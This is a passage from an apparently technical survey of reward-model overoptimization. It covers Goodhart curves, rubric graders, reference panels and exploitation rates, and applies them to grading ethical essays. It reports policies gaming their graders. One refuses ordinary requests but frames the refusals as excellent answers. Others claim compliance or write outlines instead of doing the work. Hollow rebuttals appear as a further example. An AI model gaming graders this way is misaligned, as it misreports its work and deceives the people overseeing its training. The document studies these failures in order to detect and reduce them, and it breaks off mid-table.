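One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which is right. When it chose among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Scores on a single prompt vary this erratically, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold score is also an imperfect measure of correctness,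 since the gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct one.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the average gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here a and b are positive constants whose values differ between the two formulas because they depend on the optimization method as well as the proxy. Roughly, a measures the gain from each step away from the starting policy, and b measures how quickly further steps erode that gain. The researchers interpret b mostly as extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its success at higher n was a prediction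 rather than a fit to known data.

To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative to zero:

$$a - 2bd = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

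The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so we can convert distances into numbers of essays. This example uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, and measures the gain in standard deviations of the gold score.

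| Essays to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Going from 16 essays to 147 adds only 0.10, and going on to 1,000 loses only 0.05. If the samples are independent and scores have a standard deviation of 1, a developer would need about 3,200 scored essays at each setting for that loss to be twice its standard error. A panel of philosophers could not score that many in any reasonable time, and their scores would not be gold scores anyway. A decline is much easier to detect well past the peak, where it is large.

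Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting policy than the other method does to achieve the same gain, so a developer can infer little about one method from a KL divergence that is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of b. For reinforcement learning, proxies of every size could be fit with the same value of a, and only b changed. In the example above, halving b doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 147 essays to about 24 million.

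More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training it on four times as many different comparisons clearly did.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment compared only two policies, both weak by current standards, so it is poor evidence that a strong model would be no better at exploiting a grader.

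Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Retraining the proxy on fresh judgments as the policy changes is a more promising remedy. If a and b stay the same in each of k rounds, the formula implies a peak k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues derived the underlying formula but did not test it.

### What later experiments changed

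Overoptimization can also occur without a reward model. Direct alignment methods adjust the policy itself to make preferred texts more likely and rejected ones less likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts. In place of a gold score, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary from the dataset. The hump appeared again in this win rate. When they allowed the policy to move far from its start, it often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

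The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula. The logarithm is therefore a convenient description, not an established law. Policy size mattered more than it had in 2022. The smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to overoptimization. This is probably because the policy is also the reward model in these methods, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

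The same rise and fall also appears when graders use rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run, the score from a stronger grader on unfamiliar prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues found one in 2026, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached. That score grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. Log M without the square root did nearly as well for that proxy, at 99.0%, but worse for the larger ones. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse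 a third of the labels.

This rule matters for ethics because expert judgments are scarce. Under the same paper's theoretical limit, increasing the comparisons relevant to a given prompt from 500 to 5,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about 15%. The KL divergence that a developer can usefully allow rises more, by about a third (from 6.9 to 9.2), because it grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, while the gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. A modest set of philosophers' comparisons might therefore achieve much of what a huge one could. But the experiments used a gold model's preferences and selected among ready-made answers. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

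*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy does not by itself determine the shape of the curve, so a hump is not inevitable either. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four shapes: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They also state a theorem that the curve for best-of-n changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward.

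That theorem needs a further condition. It holds for best-of-n if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the only good essays are those with proxy scores between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. The chance that the selected essay is good is then 22% for n = 2, 9% for n = 10, 54% for n = 100 and almost zero for n = 10,000. Without some such condition, a developer who sees quality fall cannot infer that it will keep falling, or that a recovery will last. Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method for finding the best value of n, but it requires true-quality scores, which do not exist for ethical essays.

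*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if very large grading errors are common enough, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy scores with almost no gain in true quality, even under a KL penalty.

### When the policy fools the gold model

In all these experiments, a rising gold score counts as improvement by definition. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a rising gold score did not mean improvement. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It labeled data for training smaller judges, which supplied the rewards for policies responding to open-ended requests.

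When judges gave a score without reasoning first, the results followed the familiar pattern in which the training score approached its maximum while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and rubrics written by the gold model did not prevent it. When judges had learned from the gold model's reasoning, the gold score rose throughout training.

The researchers then read the outputs and found that one policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and present the refusals so that graders scored them as excellent answers. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. Judges trained on the gold model's reasoning had probably picked up its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to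 exploit the judge could also exploit the gold model. Comparing graders cannot reveal this kind of shared bias.

The study also casts doubt on the common practice of choosing a grader by how well it agrees with a trusted judge on a fixed set of texts. A judge that had rubrics but gave scores without reasoning agreed with the gold model slightly better than one of the reasoning judges (0.897 against 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet training against the two produced opposite gold curves.

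In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same problem in medicine, law and finance. They used three leading models as "golden verifiers", which they described as imperfect proxies that may share biases. Very poor agreement with these verifiers was a warning sign, but the training grader that agreed best with them did not always produce the best policy. On one set of medical tasks, a policy trained with Grok 4.20 as the grader scored 0.46 and one trained with GPT-oss 20B scored 0.37, even though GPT-oss 20B agreed better with the golden verifiers. A grader that matches philosophers' verdicts on existing essays might likewise do badly once a policy is trained on its scores.

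### Adding a known bias to a clean grader

Wang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by building the flaw themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, starts with an ordinary rubric grader, whose score they call clean. A second judge looks for one particular feature in each answer, and the policy receives a bonus whenever it finds that feature:

$$\text{proxy score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b = 1 \text{ if the feature is present, otherwise } 0$$

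This lets them control their split of a score into quality, bias and noise. Because they added a bias themselves, they know exactly how much of the proxy score comes from it.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and both judges used the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The tasks were instruction-following exercises from VerInstruct and medical conversations from HealthBench. The team tried four biases on each dataset, for eight settings in total: favored words or phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free"; a polite or reassuring closing; praise for the answer within the answer; and a rigid three-part format.

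Wang and colleagues judged that gaming had begun when two conditions held at once. The gap between the average proxy score and the average clean score had to reach a threshold, and the feature had to reach a minimum frequency among answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99. Since any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they used twelve pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with frequencies of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The onset is the most common of the resulting training steps, and the range runs from the earliest to the latest. Because each bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about a fifth of all answers contain the feature.

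Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings.

| Tasks | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Closing tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Favored words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Favored words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

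The two exceptions were closing tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect those features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover within the training time.

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to accompany good work during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 5% of successful answers and 9% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.53. Within each set of tasks, the policy found biases with higher ratios sooner. A plausible reason is that training reinforces these features along with the good work they accompany, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus.

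The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. With three biases per set, both orders would come out this way by chance one time in 36, and the pattern does not hold across the two sets combined. Changing the size of the bonus in two of the settings shifted the onsets without reversing their order. For favored words on HealthBench, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

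Once gaming began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly, perhaps partly because Qwen3-4B was less able to produce it. When explicitly asked, the model produced that format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage also varied by bonus. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Its score fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus, but rose slightly with the bonuses for words (44.4) and tone (43.2), even though it gamed the grader in those cases too. In a general test in which another language model compares answers, some of the policies that gamed the grader did at least as well as the one trained without a bonus.

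Wang and colleagues ran two checks using their own judgments. Five of them labeled 120 answers for how prominent the feature was, without knowing which stage of training the answers came from. They agreed closely, and at least three gave the same label in every case. Two of them also applied the rubrics to a sample of answers, and their scores differed from the clean grader's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is about as large as the gap that defines the onset. It does not affect the onset, which depends on a bonus of known size, but it would make a small decline in the clean score weaker evidence of a decline in quality. Because the onsets were known in advance, the team could also test a detector that reads training logs.

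### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

CHERRL's biases are artificial, and the bonus rewards them almost every time. Real graders have many flaws, and each can be exploited only some of the time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied flaws that already existed in seven judges of mathematical answers, such as accepting the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, supplied the gold standard.

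They multiplied how often the starting policy writes a given pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and called the product *exposure*. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first, while the pattern the judge wrongly accepted most often was exploited first in only 6. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

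An important limitation is that the policy hardly ever wrote these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first trained it to produce them. Ethical essays probably don't need that step, because language models already write in the style of serious moral reasoning and their earliest essays are likely to include hollow rebuttals. If 30% of 256 essays contain one and the grader credits half of those, the policy receives about 38 undeserved rewards in one training step. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with fewer than about 2 expected rewards per step. The comparison is rough, because a rebuttal earns only part of an essay's score, whereas the judges in those runs marked each answer right or wrong.

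Good rebuttals are also hard to write, and in human essays they tend to accompany good work. All of this suggests that writing hollow rebuttals would be among the first ways a policy learns to exploit the grader. A developer could test this before training by having people mark a few hundred rebuttals as real or hollow, which is a smaller task than agreeing on the quality of whole essays.

### Applying the template to ethics

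Running the 2022 experiment on ethical arguments would require a gold model. The obvious approach is to fit one to philosophers' ratings, and a suitable kind of data exists. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in normative ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and other fields where nobody can look up the answer. They rated each critique for qualities such as the centrality of its target, the success of its attack on that target and the correctness of its claims. They argue that judging an argument in context is less contentious than judging a conclusion.

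In one example, the position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to marry her. One critique of the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. Raters with different moral views could agree that the model was wrong here, and a gold model that had learned to detect such mistakes would be useful.

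However, this dataset would make a narrow gold standard. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater 211, so a model fitted to the ratings would largely copy one person's judgments. Only 279 positions have two or more critiques to compare. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could predict the ratings well by recognizing from the style who wrote the text. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the team are almost always strong. A policy optimized against such a gold model might learn to imitate the team's style.

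The experiment would still be worth running, because the fitted model could produce as many labels as needed. Researchers could train rubric graders or reward models on those labels and optimize policies against them. They would learn whether the gold score for ethical arguments rises and then falls, how sharp the peak is, and whether a larger training grader delays it. They could also validate detectors. If a widening gap between two graders reliably came before the fall in the gold score, researchers would have reason to take the same warning seriously in a real training run.

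The experiment could not tell a developer when to stop training. Like any grader's score, the gold score G is the sum of quality Q and a bias B. At the peak of the gold curve G is momentarily flat, which means that

$$\frac{dQ}{dd} = -\frac{dB}{dd}$$

If the policy is still gaining points from the gold model's bias at that moment, quality is already falling. In the earlier example, a = 1 and b = 0.25. If 0.3d of the gain comes from the gold model's bias toward polished prose, quality follows 0.7d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 1.4, or about 18 essays. The experiment would show a clean gold-score curve with a clear peak at 147 essays, but by then quality would have dropped from 0.49 to 0.40.

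Using more raters would make the gold model less dependent on one person's taste, but it would not remove blind spots that the raters share. Averaging raters from different moral traditions would also hide their disagreements, so it would be better to fit a separate gold model to each tradition and compare the curves. If essay scores started to fall under both a Kantian and a utilitarian gold model at about the same point, the decline would be hard to attribute to moral outlook. If only one curve fell, the essays might just have shifted toward the other tradition's views.

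CHERRL's design carries over to ethics more easily, since it needs no agreement on what makes a moral argument good. A researcher could add a bonus for a feature that every tradition considers worthless, such as a stock sentence calling the question profound, and would then know exactly when the policy began to exploit it. A bonus for decisive recommendations would not work, because some philosophers think decisiveness improves an essay. But the clean score would still come from an ordinary grader. If that grader already credits hollow rebuttals, the policy can learn to write more of them during the same run, and the experiment will count the extra points as an improvement in quality.

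## Training runs scored again by independent graders

In an ordinary training run, developers don't plant the grader's flaws, so they don't know in advance how much of a rise in score comes from those flaws. They can still have another grader score each checkpoint's answers on the same rubric. Because the answers and criteria are the same, any difference between the two scores comes from the graders. In 2026, several teams did this for policies that answered medical and scientific questions.

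### Counting the credits that a panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four runs, two on medical questions and two on scientific ones. In each subject, one run used a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference grader was a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), with the same rubrics and grading instructions.

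On answers from the untrained policy, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and when it disagreed, it usually gave credit that the majority had denied. In science, it did this on 20% of all criteria and denied credit that the majority had given on only 4%.

Some of the gap between two graders therefore exists before training begins. To isolate what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

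$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here w is the weight of criterion k for prompt i. N is 1 if the training grader has newly credited the criterion, J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and each is otherwise 0.

Suppose a policy writes essays on 100 family dilemmas, and the rubric for each resembles the one for the care-home promise. At the latest checkpoint, the training grader newly credits 40 essays for addressing an objection (weight 3) and 30 for naming an assumption (weight 2). All three panel members reject 25 of the objections and 6 of the assumptions. The exploitation rate is

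$$\frac{25 \times 3 + 6 \times 2}{40 \times 3 + 30 \times 2} = \frac{87}{180} \approx 48\%$$

On 8 more of the objections, two panel members deny credit and the third gives it. Those 8 do not count as exploitation. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 62%.

Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as incorrect only when the whole panel rejects it, so they call their rates lower bounds on the true share of incorrect credits. This holds if the unanimous rejections are correct, but models can be unanimously wrong. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

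### Weak and strong training graders

With the weak training grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Answers can improve even when the rate is 65%. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell slightly to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising.

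Running out of easy criteria may have contributed to the rising rate of undeserved credits, but the strong grader's runs suggest it was not the main cause. A policy probably learns the easy criteria first. The rest are harder to meet honestly, so undeserved credits could become a larger share of new credits even if their number never grew. But the strong grader's policies also used up the easy criteria, and their rates stayed flat. In total, the weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong grader.

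Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with more capable policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored these policies higher, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The team also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded using the benchmark's own physician-written rubrics. The untrained policy scored 0.214. Under the weak training grader, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper puts the loss at 25%, but its table implies 19%.) Under the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The fall in the weak run is small, so the final gap of 0.039 between the two runs is better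 evidence that the choice of training grader affected the answers. This test is not entirely independent, though, because OpenAI made GPT-4.1, both training graders and one of the three panel members.

A stronger grader also cannot correct flaws in the rubric. In the medical run, graders working without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong grader.

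### Three ways of giving undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the training grader was wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types of error, each with two subtypes. The examples in this table are invented and concern the care-home promise.

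| Error | Share | Criterion | What the grader wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial credit for a compound criterion** | 36.0% | | |
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | States the duty to keep the promise and the duty to protect him | An essay that discusses only his safety |
| Incomplete list | 3.1% | Considers at least three alternatives to a care home | An essay that considers only a paid carer |
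| **Treating the implicit as explicit** | 34.6% | | |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | States that dementia may have changed what he wants | "He now has dementia" |
| Missing support | 16.6% | Explains why the promise still has weight | "The promise still matters" |
| **Imprecise checking** | 29.4% | | |
| Substituted concept | 8.3% | Discusses whether he can still consent to a move | A paragraph on whether he would be happy there |
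| Right topic only | 21.1% | Argues that his falls change what the promise requires | A paragraph that mentions the falls and the promise but never connects them |

The grading instructions required all parts of a criterion to hold before a grader gave credit, so a failure to explain the rule was not why graders gave credit when a part was missing. The proportions of each type of error were also nearly the same for both training graders, in both subjects and throughout training. A stronger grader seems to make fewer errors but of the same types, so a developer could check essays for the same errors whichever grader they use.

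Some of these categories are easier to apply to ethics than others. A missing conjunct should be easy to recognize, since an essay either mentions the promise or does not. Inferred content is harder to judge, because philosophers often supply an unstated premise when they read an argument charitably, and a grader that does the same may be reading well. Substituted concepts are also hard, because it is itself a philosophical question whether honoring a person's past wishes amounts to respecting their autonomy. If the rubric's authors do not specify how charitably to read, two competent graders can disagree, and the exploitation rate will include some of their disagreements as errors.

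### Following a run with two graders

*Rubric Dropout* uses a simpler protocol with a single reference grader. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers a fixed set of test questions outside its training data. Both the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the answers. Claude costs about 20 times as much per word, so it is too expensive to score every training answer but affordable for occasional checks.

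In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the reference score fell from its peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training grader's score kept climbing. By then the policy was earning about 98% of the available reward on the training questions, so a developer who looked only at the training log would have seen a nearly perfect result. The science run showed the same pattern with a larger drop in the reference score, from 67.5% to about 46%.

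Each peak score is the highest of about 30 evaluations, so luck probably raised it a little and exaggerated the later decline. This matters for the 3-point fall in medicine, but it can hardly explain the fall of more than 21 points in science.

When the graders disagreed, the training grader was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600 of the medical run, the training grader alone credited 41.5% of the criteria, while the reference grader alone credited 2.5%. In science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. This pattern could arise without gaming if the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, is simply lenient. The evidence for gaming is that the gap between the graders' scores widened during training, from 29 to as much as 44 points in medicine, whereas a fixed leniency would have kept it constant.

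The study's remedy is to drop a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. All answers to the same question are scored on the same shortened list, and evaluation uses the full rubric. When the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with half the criteria dropped, its average reference score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% when none were dropped. Peak scores hardly changed, so the main effect was a smaller decline after the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none.

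The gain in medicine is less certain than the one in science. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, a medical run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and half the criteria dropped. Its late average was 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, compared with 23.2% for the run that dropped no criteria. Differences of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

### The same grader with stricter instructions

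A developer can also obtain a second judgment from the training grader itself. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning with rubrics, using Qwen3-32B as the training grader. In one method, the policy first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the rubric score.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, this policy often described a good answer instead of writing one. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that its derivation was factual, complete, at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The grader gave it full marks. A policy prepared differently wrote out actual formulas for the same task and scored 0.65.

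A keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75% of the first policy's answers. Qwen3-32B then graded the flagged answers again, with new instructions to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.422 under the new instructions, and to 0.404 after the quotation check.

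The other policy's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop is not strong evidence of honest work, because the search had flagged only 1.7% of the policy's answers and the rest kept their old scores. The average could not have fallen by more than 0.017, whatever was wrong with the unflagged answers.

In a separate run, the larger model was not instructed to maximize its score, and the policy found a different shortcut. It wrote outlines with directions to discuss a point or provide an example, one of which scored 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered that policy's average from 0.677 to 0.362. In both cases the researchers had read the answers and knew which shortcut to warn the grader about, and those instructions may not help the grader catch a new one.

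The same behavior could easily appear in moral essays. A grader following the stricter instructions would give no credit for "This essay gives the strongest objection a fair hearing," because the sentence only claims compliance. The hollow rebuttal about the care home would be harder to catch. It names an objection and contains a sentence that sounds like a reply, so a grader could quote both and pass the quotation check. A keyword search would also flag many good essays, because philosophers often announce what they are about to argue. It would probably work better to make the grader quote the sentence that gives someone who holds the objection a reason to drop it.

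### What makes a grader independent

Reference graders can differ from the training grader in their model family, their training data, their instructions and how developers use them. Early evidence on which differences matter came from *ensembles*, in which several reward models score each answer and the policy trains on a combination of their scores, such as the average. Researchers hoped that the other models' scores would offset any one model's error.

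Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the sample of text it learns from. They then made five reward models from each, again varying only the seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they began to disagree when one of them selected the best of many answers. Reward models built from the same language model as the selecting one scored its choices higher than the other reward models did. Graders with a common origin therefore tend to overrate the same texts.

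Ensembles whose members differed in their initial training helped. On a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the summaries they selected higher than the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that shared their initial training and 85% for single reward models. But some errors were common to every member. Policies trained for helpfulness came to write about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members' scores differ usefully on borderline cases, but that far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Averaging the scores does not remove this error, which is another case of extremal Goodhart.

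A reference grader can also miss gaming if it shares training data with the reward model. The study used two evaluators, and PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the reward models' human preference data, detected more gaming than the one that had.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has a more recent example, in which two graders scored the same answers on the same set of physicians' criteria. After training, the policy's score fell by 8.2 points with a grader from the training grader's own family and by 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from another family. The graders' scales differ (they gave the untrained model 78 and 54 points respectively), so the two losses are not directly comparable. Their marks on individual criteria are more informative. The first grader gave credit where DeepSeek denied it on 27.5% of the criteria before training and about 45% after, so the policy had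 moved toward answers that the first grader's family overrates by DeepSeek's standard.

Choosing a grader from another company may not help at all. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of three of Google's Gemini models. Changing the prompt format so that graders rated each answer before picking the better one made no difference on average. The new instructions in *OPD Before RL* had a large effect, but they described a specific flaw, whereas a new format gives the grader no information about what to look for. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the panel's information from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, although the mixed panel's majority verdicts were slightly less accurate than those of a panel of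 three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%).

A reference grader can also lose its independence after training. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints of equal quality and keeps the one with the highest reference score. If chance moves each score by about 1 point, the winner will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Scoring the winner on new dilemmas removes this inflation, but if the checkpoints differ in style, the developer will also have picked the style that the grader overrates, and the new scores will still reflect that bias. The same bias builds up more slowly when developers adjust the rubric or the training settings until the reference score improves. The final comparison should therefore use a grader that had no part in these choices, and preferably none in writing the rubric.

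Independent graders can also confirm that a policy improved. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes policies that search for documents and answer questions from them. Two graders from other model families, neither of which supplied the reward or was given the rubric, confirmed the direction of the improvement at every rubric weight tested. The paper argues that a policy could not produce this result by exploiting the training signal. That is plausible if the policy exploits quirks peculiar to the training grader, but too strong if it exploits preferences that many models share. In addition, one of the two graders was Mistral-7B, a version of which was among the small, error-prone judges in Hossain and colleagues' main test.

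### Calibrating a panel for moral argument

Mahmoud and colleagues could compare their panel with experts, a check that nobody has for moral essays. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. The researchers measured agreement using macro-F1, a score that gives equal importance to both kinds of mark and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, about as well as human graders agree with one another in similar work. The panel's unanimous rejections scored about 80 against the experts' marks.

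This support is limited even in medicine, because the strong training grader also scored 80. The experts' marks therefore give no reason to trust the panel over that grader, and either could be right when the panel rejects 15% to 28% of the grader's new credits. The case against the weak grader is stronger, since it scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But the experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against either grader. The panel may be less accurate on answers from a policy trained against a grader, especially if it shares that grader's errors.

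No panel has a comparable calibration for moral argument. If the exploitation rate for the care-home essays reached 65%, a developer would know that three models reject most of the new credits, but not whether philosophers would. All three might favor balanced, tentative essays and refuse credit for a blunt rebuttal that works. Rates in ethics could also be higher or lower than in medicine. Rebuttals are harder to check than facts, so the training grader might give more undeserved credit, but the panel might miss the same errors, which would lower the measured rate.

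Calibration would be feasible if philosophers marked single criteria instead of whole essays. With eight criteria per essay, 400 essays would give as many marks as the experts supplied in each subject. The essays should come from both early and late checkpoints, and the philosophers from several traditions. A utilitarian and a Kantian could probably agree on whether an essay gives any reason for putting the father's safety before the promise, even if they disagree about whether the reason is good. The developer could then calculate the exploitation rate using only the criteria on which the philosophers agree with one another and with the panel. However, these may be the least important criteria. The developer could probably keep the criterion for naming everyone affected but might have to drop the one for weighing the duties well.

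## The same answers scored under other criteria, or none

Graders that apply the same rubric share its gaps, however accurate they are. To find those gaps, researchers have the grader judge the same answers without a rubric, or score them on criteria not used in training.

### With the rubric and without it

Mahmoud and colleagues compared judgments made with and without the rubric on 500 medical prompts. They used the run with the strong training grader, where the exploitation rate had stayed low. The three panel models compared an answer from the untrained policy with one from the end of training. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% without it. Neither method produced a tie on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel favored the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without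 it, while the opposite happened on 8.

The rubric-free graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
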